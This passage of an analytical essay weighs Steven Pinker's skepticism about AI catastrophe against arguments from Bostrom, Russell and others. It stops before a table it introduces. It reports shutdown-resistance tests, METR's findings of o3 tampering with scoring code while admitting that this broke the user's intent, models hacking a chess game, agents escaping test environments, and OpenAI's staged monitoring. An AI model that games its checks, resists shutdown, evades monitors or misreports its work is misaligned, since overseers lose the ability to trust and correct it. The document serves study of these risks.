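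Pinker wrote in 2018 that there were "no signs of foom", and he was right at the time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. Recursive self-improvement has therefore begun in a mild form, with people still in charge of the research. AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. There has been nothing like the takeoff over a few days that Bostrom considered possible in 2003, and METR's time horizons have grown over months.

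Pinker was wrong about whether anyone was trying to build AGI. He wrote that as far as he knew there were "no projects to build an AGI", in part because it would be "commercially dubious". DeepMind had for years described its mission as solving intelligence, and one of its founders, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), published a few months before *Enlightenment Now*, found 45 such projects, including DeepMind and OpenAI. In April 2018, two months after Pinker's book came out, OpenAI published a charter that committed it to trying to build AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets that definition may be hard to measure, but the definition doesn't require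 the godlike omniscience Pinker had objected to.

### Chip factories

Pinker borrowed another argument against foom from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. Even if a superintelligent AI could design a faster processor in an instant, somebody would still have to manufacture it, in a plant that needs a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world, airlocks, filters and specialized equipment. Building all this would take time, however clever the design.

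The chip market of 2026 partly supports Naam's argument. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), the market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory-chip capacity. Memory is scarce enough to raise the price of phones and computers. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth is very fast for an industry, but far too slow to support an intelligence explosion over a weekend.

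But Naam's story covers only one way for an AI to improve. An AI can also write better software for existing chips, or choose better experiments to run on them, as Opus 5.5 did. And existing data centers can run Aaronson's thousands of copies working together, without a new kind of processor. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit.

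### The brain in a vat

Pinker wrote that without human cooperation, an AGI that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". In his later essay, he wrote that it would have to build its own processors, the infrastructure that supplies them and robots to connect it to the world, and that it could not do this unless its "human victims" worked to give it control. He is still right about the physical infrastructure. Today's AI systems can't run a chip plant or a power grid without people, and they would stop working if everyone stopped maintaining the computers.

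This argument is weak because it depends on people withholding cooperation, and people willingly cooperate with AI all the time. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's competing agent in a month and a half. Users can still disconnect their accounts, and an agent that orders groceries is a long way from controlling a country, but an agent that can write to people and pay them has a way to get physical work done without a body.

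In the 2020 debate, Russell offered a precedent from the computer scientist Danny Hillis. A fossil-fuel company behaves somewhat like a machine with a badly chosen objective. It acts entirely through its employees, whose own wishes for the future count for little, and Russell thought the industry had outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage, according to the Future of Life Institute transcript. Even on Pinker's account, the industry got all the help it needed from people pursuing their own interests, and an AI might get help in the same way.

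## The claim that a machine would have no motive to take power

Even a machine that could get all the human help it needed would not take over unless it had a reason to, and Pinker saw no such reason. He argued that people often want power because evolution made them that way, and that engineers don't have to build the same desire into a machine. This argument, which he has made since 2014, is mostly correct, but it doesn't address the reason Bostrom and Russell give for expecting trouble.

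### Alpha males, conquistadors and shmoos

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compared the fear of AI to a religion, and the website Edge published his essay with comments from other thinkers. Pinker commented that stories of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He developed the point the next year in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). In outline, he argues:

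1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. It does not determine what the goal is.
2. Human intelligence comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals, because natural selection is a competition.
3. Engineers design machines, so a machine need not have those goals.
4. Anyone who expects an intelligent machine to want power is therefore projecting human psychology onto it.

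Pinker found it telling that so few prophets of doom imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. In the 2018 chapter, as adapted in Popular Science, he wrote of "ruthless conquistadors" instead. He compared the fear of takeover to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He wrote that a designed machine could just as easily think like a shmoo, a comic-strip creature that cheerfully barbecues itself for people to eat.

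This is a good answer to people who reason that humans wiped out the dodo, so a smarter machine will wipe out humans. Four days after the date on Lanier's essay, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) agreed that expecting a megalomaniac machine would be anthropomorphism. But it replied that MIRI was worried about machines like Bostrom's calculator of pi, which would take over only as a means to an end.

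The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recalls explaining this theory to Pinker during a panel discussion in Brussels in October 2017, probably too late to change a book due out in February. But Pinker was still using the old argument in 2022. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quotes him calling it a mistake to imagine that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and readers there complained that he had again ignored the other side's actual argument.

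### Where Pinker and Bostrom agree

Pinker's argument starts from the orthogonality thesis. He pointed this out himself, according to the Future of Life Institute transcript of his 2020 debate with Russell, though he called the term a "fancy-schmancy way" of referring to an idea of David Hume's. The 18th-century philosopher wrote that reason is the slave of the passions, which Pinker takes to mean that reasoning can tell you how to get what you want but not what to want.

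Bostrom also cites Hume, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with more or less any goal could exist.

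Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with a warning against the mistake Pinker describes. Its example is old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed, without questioning it, that a giant insect would find a human woman attractive.

The orthogonality thesis allows for both shmoos and conquistadors, so by itself it is no reason for comfort or alarm. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are skilled enough, it will pursue the goal they chose. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. If nobody knows its goal, people can still ask which means would serve almost any goal. Pinker's argument addresses the second case, inherited motives, but the fear of superintelligence rests mainly on the third, known as instrumental convergence.

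### Staying on to finish the job

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained the idea with a chess robot in a conference talk, posted as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives a version that his nine-year-old nephew could follow. A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is turned off, so it should keep people from turning it off. The same reasoning leads to most of the other subgoals Bostrom discusses, and to the machine making copies of itself. Omohundro says this reasoning applies to companies and bacteria as well as to machines. He allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

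Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which Bostrom thinks is misleading because the word invites Pinker's objection. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, he notes, but many people do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. They don't need an instinct from natural selection to do this, and a machine could likewise seek power without any desire for power, so Pinker's fourth step doesn't follow from the other three.

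Russell's version is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose its planner gets one point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way; otherwise it is certain to succeed. Disabling the switch first removes the risk of being switched off but adds a 1% chance of spilling the coffee. The last column shows what happens if the designers subtract half a point for disabling the switch.

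| Plan | Chance of delivery | Expected score | Expected score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disable the switch | 99% | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Under the original scoring, the planner disables the switch because doing so scores 0.99 and leaving it alone scores 0.80, even though survival is not part of the score. With the penalty, it leaves the switch alone, and any penalty above 0.19 would be enough.

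Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made much the same argument as Pinker in a 2019 article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the dispute that followed. LeCun said that designers would obviously include safeguards in the objective, just as carmakers include brakes, and that a coffee-fetching robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If disabling its off switch brought a 30% chance of failure, a plan that included disabling it would score only 0.70, and the robot would leave the switch alone even without a penalty.

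They are right about robots like this one, but the safeguard is harder to design than it looks. If the delivery is worth 100 points, disabling the switch gains the robot 19 points, so a penalty of half a point is too small to deter it. The penalty also covers only what the designers described, so the robot could still gain by hiding a fault that would make people want to use the switch.

The designers could instead give the robot its full point whenever someone switches it off. Leaving the switch alone would then score 1.00, slightly more than disabling it. But a robot that expected to fail at its job would now have a reason to get itself switched off. Training may not solve the problem either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that punishing a model when it visibly seeks power could reward it for seeking power discreetly.

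LeCun's point about the finished job doesn't apply to a machine with an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi or making money on the stock market, because there is always more to do.

### The iPhone and the honeybee

Pinker addressed the survival argument in the 2020 debate and called it fallacious. He said his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down. Engineers could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as it lost power, but nobody would buy one. In nature, a honeybee dies when it stings you, because evolution has made it protect the colony rather than itself.

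These examples refute the claim that every complex or intelligent system must try to survive. But Bostrom claims only that a system will have a reason to survive if it has a goal for the future, can plan, and can do more to achieve that goal by continuing to exist. An iPhone has no plan that breaking it would disrupt, so it isn't a counterexample.

The bee is a better example, but it supports the opposing argument. A machine that values survival only as a means should give it up whenever its own destruction would better serve its goal, and the bee does something similar for the colony. The bee is also an odd choice of reassurance, because it dies attacking someone it treats as a threat to the hive, which shows that it can be dangerous to people without caring about its own life.

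A defender of Pinker could say that AI systems are more like the phone. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) argues against Omohundro that a program's goals have meaning only within the space it searches. A chess program considers only chess moves, so it can't consider seizing a power station. This was true of the chess programs of 2018. But the language models that Palisade Research told to beat the chess engine Stockfish could do anything the computer allowed, and o3 usually tried to hack the game. How far a machine will go to reach its goal depends partly on which actions it can take, and companies keep giving their agents more actions to choose from.

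### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle mathematically whether the worry is just anthropomorphism in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). A later version of the paper cites the Pinker–Russell debate. They define a machine's power in a given situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. By this definition, more options give a machine more power. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, a machine stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, and a machine that can choose the better of two gets 2/3.

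They then prove that, in many environments, most goals favor keeping options open. Suppose a machine can end up switched off or in room A, B or C, and these outcomes are worth 9, 5, 3 and 1 points in some order. Being off is worth the most in only six of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the best plan is to avoid shutdown. The result doesn't depend on those four numbers, because for every goal that makes being off the best outcome, there are three others, each swapping the value of being off with that of a different room. The same reasoning applies to *Pac-Man*, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

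So the tendency to avoid shutdown can come from the structure of the situation and doesn't require testosterone. But the theorems assume a machine that always finds the best plan, in a finite world that it can fully observe. They also assume that all possible goals are equally likely, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense would take power away from others.

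In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks such arguments conflate three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems concern the first claim, but predicting a takeover requires the third, which is much stronger.

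Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds important truth in the idea that AI agents would tend to seek power, but notes that it predicts nothing when none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, which is often the case. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence but concedes that you can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive without knowing how strong the incentive is.

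Thorstad is right that usefulness doesn't imply catastrophe, and this is a better objection than Pinker's. But his own restraint comes from his other values, and people disagree about whether machines will have such values. The coffee robot has none. Thorstad expects language models to do better because they understand morality well. That is some comfort, but METR found that models cheated even when they could recognize that users wouldn't want it, so a model that knows the right answer won't necessarily act on it.

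### Models that resist shutdown

Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Since then, some models have resisted being switched off in tests. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarizes the largest set of these tests, in which Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 leading models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered with a shutdown to complete a task. The rate of interference reached 97% in one case, despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

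This looks much like the coffee robot, but researchers disagree about what it means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies and rates their evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. In one study, the models could preserve their goal only by taking a harmful action, so they may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Some also cited the interests of the organization they worked for, not their own. In the other study, the behavior became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Both studies used dramatic emergencies, and neither looked for less obvious behavior such as gathering resources or concealing abilities.

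A model can also learn self-preserving talk from examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, and the models then argued against shutdown in new situations. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a model's choice to keep running in a test doesn't show that it has a motive to survive.

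Ordinary training data contain many such examples, since language models learn from the writing of people who fear death and tell stories about robots that refuse to die. If imitation explains the test results, Pinker's contrast between evolved minds and designed ones fails, because a machine can acquire an evolved creature's motives, or at least its behavior, without anyone designing them in.

Why a model resists shutdown also affects what developers should do. Training on different examples might remove an imitated fear of death. It would help less with a model that resists because it has inferred that it can't finish its task once it is off, and Bostrom expects more intelligent systems to notice such reasons more often. Palisade's results fit the second explanation somewhat better, since the models interfered with shutdown while trying to complete a task, but they don't rule out imitation.

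## The claim that a dangerous machine would understand its orders and be tested first

Pinker knew that a machine might do harm without wanting power, by carrying out a badly chosen goal, and he answered that fear separately. In the chapter that Popular Science adapted, he lists some of the scenarios people have proposed and adds, "I am not making these up." A machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. Another, told to maximize human happiness, puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. If it learned what happiness is from photographs of smiling faces, it might instead fill the galaxy with trillions of microscopic smiley faces.

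He calls these stories "self-refuting" because they need two very odd characters:

- designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it;
- an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire people's brains but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

Clever people do foolish things, so a story about foolish designers doesn't refute itself. Pinker's argument makes more sense as a claim that such disasters are extremely unlikely, because two safeguards would both have to fail before anyone got hurt. A machine that understands what people want won't flood the town, and if it does misunderstand, its designers will find out when they test it.

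### Common sense as a safeguard

Pinker writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He thinks the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means. He says a robot told to "Kill the light" would pull out a pistol and shoot it only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*. By this standard, a machine that drowned a town to get the water level right would be incompetent at controlling a dam.

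Mitchell made a similar argument against Russell in her October 2019 opinion piece. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that has to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell expected a generally intelligent machine's objectives to develop along with the rest of its mind, "as a result of being embedded in human society and culture", so engineers could not simply insert them. She also thought general intelligence could not exist without common sense, values and social judgment, which would restrain the machine as it pursued those objectives.

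Mitchell suspected that even human failings, such as emotions and "irrational" biases, might be necessary for living in groups and thinking flexibly. A machine without them would then remain a narrow savant. She admitted that she couldn't prove this. The idea is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people who grow up in human society end up with very different values, and some become tyrants.

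Davis had worked out a more practical version in 2014, in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote in the book that any definition of a moral term must ultimately come down to a programming language and the addresses of memory registers, and he thought the problem deserved some of the next generation's best mathematicians. Davis pointed out that Bostrom used the difficulty of computer vision to show how hard ethics would be, while assuming that somebody would solve computer vision. Davis considered an understanding of ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a machine would need this understanding to follow a story, and even more to manipulate people as Bostrom feared, because people don't trust someone who seems completely amoral. Davis could not see why it would be technically hard to make a machine follow human morality once the machine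 understood it.

Davis proposed that the designers choose a group of admirable dead people whose biographies the machine has read, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because a machine might change the minds of living ones. Davis meant the rule as a minimum standard that would keep a machine from exterminating or enslaving anyone, not as a guide to everyday decisions.

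Bostrom wanted a superintelligence to look for a better morality than ours. Davis thought this was dangerous because the machine might conclude, like the giant king in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are vermin. He said he would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

Davis's rule has an advantage over a list of values, because nobody has to write down everything people care about. The machine can draw on what it knows about those people. But it also has to judge what they would have thought of things they never imagined, and a machine that already has some other goal has a reason to judge in its own favor, so the rule works only if the machine is trying to apply it honestly.

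According to McLaughlin, Marcus and Davis had a similar hope for the instruction that a robot may not injure a human being. A robot can't obey this unless it can foresee, for instance, that hot oil will burn the child standing next to the stove. Marcus and Davis were right that the rule requires common sense, and that the robots of 2019 did not have enough of it. But the rule also works only if the robot cares whether the child gets burned.

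### Knowing and caring

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had claimed that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for the sake of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell grants that the machine may well understand them. But he argues that if its best plan causes problems for people, those problems must involve something that people value and that its designers left out of its goals. The machine can therefore understand the problems and still have no reason to avoid them, because they are "none of its concern."

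Davis's own example of manipulation supports Russell here. A machine that uses its knowledge of morality to manipulate people understands morality without being guided by it, much like a good con artist.

Pinker had also given Russell an argument. A few paragraphs before he calls the stories self-refuting, he insists that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, being smart enough to know what people meant is not the same as wanting to do it. Pinker can make the two passages consistent by assuming, as he may have, that engineers will give the machine the goal of doing what people mean, so that understanding people better would make it serve them better. But the machine would then be safe because of its goal, which its intelligence would not have supplied, and someone would still have to work out how to give it that goal.

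Mitchell can avoid this difficulty because she denies that intelligence and values are separate. Her claim is about how minds develop, so it depends on what happens when people build increasingly capable machines.

### One goal or a thousand

In his 2020 debate with Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute transcript, Pinker objected that stories about dangerous AI always involve a machine with one goal, when even "the stupid artifacts that we live with" have several. Carmakers design a car to do more than get from A to B as fast as possible, he said, so they also give it a steering wheel, brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He agreed that an extremely powerful optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but said that such a machine would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent".

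Russell thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves the way we would wish. In that sense, an intelligent machine is safe by definition, but nobody knows how to build one.

Russell called the number of goals a red herring. Uber's software, for instance, already takes several into account when it plans your trip to the airport. When goals conflict, a machine has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and if it does this consistently, it ranks the possible futures from best to worst, however many goals it has. The important question is whether people would agree with that ranking. Russell was sure they wouldn't, because designers who thought of a thousand goals would still have missed far more. Lists of human values never mention the color of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange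 with pink stripes.

Russell said a machine will usually push whatever its designers forgot to mention to extremes, because this gets it more of what they did mention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine controls a reservoir holding 100 units of water and gets a point for every unit that reaches either the city or the farms.

| What the designers have specified | The machine's best plan | Points |
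|---|---|---|
| Water for the city and the farms | Send them all 100 units, so the river below the dam runs dry | 100 |
| The same, but the river must get 10 units | Send them 90 units | 90 |
| No change, but the machine now also controls some wells | Send them 90 units, plus 30 pumped from under a wetland | 120 |

This machine has two goals, but it still dries up the river, because every unit of water left there lowers its score by a point and brings no benefit in return. The designers fix this with a new rule. Later the machine gains an option they had not considered, and it drains the wetland.

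Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal and that no system is completely free of risk. Russell compared the stories to the philosopher G. E. Moore's arguments against defining a good decision as one that maximizes pleasure. He said nobody calls Moore naive for following a bad definition to its absurd conclusion. Russell then challenged Pinker to write out the correct objective, so that people like Bostrom could look for ways it would fail. Pinker did not try, but he accepted Russell's worry about machines that pursue a ranking of futures by any means available, and contrasted those machines with tools that solve specific problems.

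Russell's logic is right. Cars with brakes and mufflers polluted the air for decades before regulators made manufacturers add catalytic converters, so Pinker's example includes an omission that somebody had to notice. But Russell accepted that adding more to the objective reduces the risk, and a drained wetland is far less serious than human extinction. For an omission like this to cause extinction, the machine would need far more options than a reservoir offers, and people would have to be unable to stop it.

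Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want. He told Pinker that this too could go wrong, because a machine that learns people's preferences might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Davis had chosen dead people for his rule so that a machine could not change their preferences.

### Language models understand, and some cheat anyway

Language models have since shown that the skeptics were largely right that a machine would understand its orders rather than take them too literally. If you ask a model that controls your lamps to kill the light, it turns off the lamp. It can explain why nobody who asks for a steady water level wants a flooded town, and it can make a good guess at what Davis's admirable dead people would have disapproved of. The models learned moral concepts from human writing, much as Davis expected, and no programmer had to define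 happiness in terms of memory registers. They also fit Mitchell's picture of a machine that acquires its values from human culture better than Russell's picture of engineers who insert an objective.

In June 2025, METR published a study of models that understood what the user wanted and did something else. METR had been giving them difficult tasks in programming and AI research. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and METR's scoring software compared the program's output with a correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring software for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any comparison with its answer came out true.

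METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR contrasts this with an older program that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. That program also exploited its score, but it had no concept of a boat race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

Plain instructions hardly helped. METR added one of four instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. When told to solve the task in the intended way, or told not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. General instructions like these were supposed to work once a machine had enough common sense to understand them.

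METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on its main collection of software tasks, though it may have missed some cases. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Human testers could earn more money with a higher score, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

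METR cautioned that on some tasks, o3 consistently said its shortcuts were what the user intended, and that it may have treated others as a game where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. The version about helping scientists was contrived, and o3 could probably tell. METR also thought the cheating was fairly harmless, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

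The likely cause is how companies train these models. They use reinforcement learning to get high scores on tasks that a computer can check, and cheating is a good way to get them. They also train models to do what users want, but METR's tests probably looked more like the scored tasks. A model can learn what users want from one kind of training and learn to go after the score from another. This is close to what Russell told Brooks, although o3 was tampering with a test and had no plan to subvert society.

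Developers can train this behavior away to some extent. In Gray Swan's comparison, some later models cheated far less. But METR warned that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches rewards the cheating it misses, a problem that also arises when developers punish visible power-seeking. METR thought it would be safer to use the monitor to find the loophole and then repair the scoring program. Developers need these methods because a model can understand what the user wants and still cheat.

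### Safety culture

Pinker also argues, in his 2019 essay, that people test machines before they rely on them. He says prophets of doom ignore one of the great successes of modern societies, the reduction in accidents. At the start of the 20th century, Western countries tolerated very high numbers of deaths and injuries in factories, homes and traffic. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to bring in many regulations, safety devices and design changes. The rates of fatal accidents at work, at home and in transportation have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of that century. Pinker found it absurd to suppose that the same societies would "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

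It is an impressive record, but engineers achieved it by learning from accidents. Cars became safer because people could study many crashes and improve the next car. Nobody could learn this way from an accident that killed everyone. Smaller accidents might give enough warning if they came first and had similar causes. In the 2020 debate, Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected people to see early warnings and then either solve the problem or severely restrict the technology.

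Russell still thought Pinker had misunderstood safety culture. In his 2019 article, he writes that safety culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it. For example, an engineer reviewing a reactor plan asks what happens if the molten sodium in the pipes touches water. Russell was asking that sort of question about AI, so it made no sense to tell him that safety culture had made it unnecessary. He also observed that the same advanced societies had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming.

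Pinker answered in the debate that he was all for anticipating failures, but he thought one example from Russell's book, giving the whole human race tumors in order to cure cancer, was too far-fetched to belong in ordinary engineering. If anyone needed a warning against that, he said, "Perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community." He added that alarm also does harm. Fear of nuclear power, he said, had kept countries from adopting it as France did, and adopting it would have helped a great deal against climate change. But Russell argued from the same history that the nuclear industry lost the public's trust because it had not taken the risks seriously enough. Both were partly right, since bad accidents and exaggerated reactions to them can each set a technology back.

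Pinker liked to quote Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. He took this to mean that safe AI is simply AI. But civil engineers can talk this way because they know how to calculate whether a bridge will stand up. The remark describes how AI engineering ought to work and is no evidence that it already works that way.

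In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Russell also gave an example of capable people who used the wrong objective. By his account, LeCun had told him that you would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it all over the world. Russell asked about optimizing for clicks, and LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun replied, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective." In Russell's telling, Facebook did correct its mistake, as Pinker would expect, but only after it had used the system on an enormous scale.

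Russell also did not think that testing could settle the matter. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a flaw that caused some arithmetic errors. Engineers can at least check arithmetic against right answers, but to test a superintelligent machine properly, they would need to know how it and the whole world would affect each other. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine raises a further problem, because a machine that behaves well only while doing so suits its purposes would pass its tests.

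In his 2014 review, Davis recommended precautions that did not depend on predicting the machine's behavior. He would leave the power grid and nuclear weapons to conventional programs that people understand well. Every robot would contain an off switch that it could not reach, which might cut the power or, "if you want something more dramatic", set off a small grenade. He thought this would be very easy because people build the robots. He was also willing to consider rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence.

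He thought these precautions were adequate partly because he doubted that a superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Animal brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but no animal gained control of the planet. A superintelligence might therefore have only as much power over us as an elephant has over a mouse, which is far less than a human has.

### Testing at OpenAI in 2026

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI tested both Pinker's confidence and Davis's switch. AI agents that the company had created broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, according to a Reuters report by Seetharaman. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

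The company's response looked a lot like the safety culture that Pinker describes. As it explained in August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, which now works in stages:

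1. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its written reasoning.
3. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious concern.
4. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

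OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. A company that didn't care about safety probably wouldn't pay that much extra.

Pinker assumed that engineers would test a machine before giving it power, but the agents did their damage during a test. To find out what an agent will do with real tools, you have to give it fairly realistic ones, and a capable enough agent can use them to get out of the test environment. OpenAI likewise concluded that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

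There was a second escape in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, that the kill switch failed, and that OpenAI paused training again. An off switch evidently takes more work than Davis expected, even when the engineers have built the whole system. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new precautions for research, use by its own staff, and release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

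The best evidence for Pinker is that OpenAI gave up a valuable product after testing it and finding a fault. On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison.

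The fault itself is harder to fit into Pinker's account. He had argued that avoiding harmful behavior is part of intelligence, but according to Zeff, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help and worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

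Dishonesty also makes testing less reliable. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

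Russell's view of safety culture has also held up well. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules when it announced the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the rules dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical. The company had therefore written down failures that had not yet happened, as Russell said engineers should. By August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

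OpenAI no longer waits until release to test for misalignment. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. This requirement is stricter than anything Pinker predicted in 2018, and OpenAI adopted it because of the kind of danger he had told people not to worry about.

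## Whether doubts about capability answer the argument about misalignment

Someone can believe that AI is a century away from human intelligence and still expect it to be dangerous when it gets there. The skeptical books often treated these as one question. They are easier to tell apart if you split the case for worrying in 2019 into five premises:

1. People will build AI that is far more capable than they are.
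2. It may come soon.
3. Its goals may be wrong.
4. People may be unable to correct it.
5. Preparing now helps.

The table shows which premises each writer disputed, in the books or in articles and interviews from around the same time. A blank means the writer barely discussed the premise.

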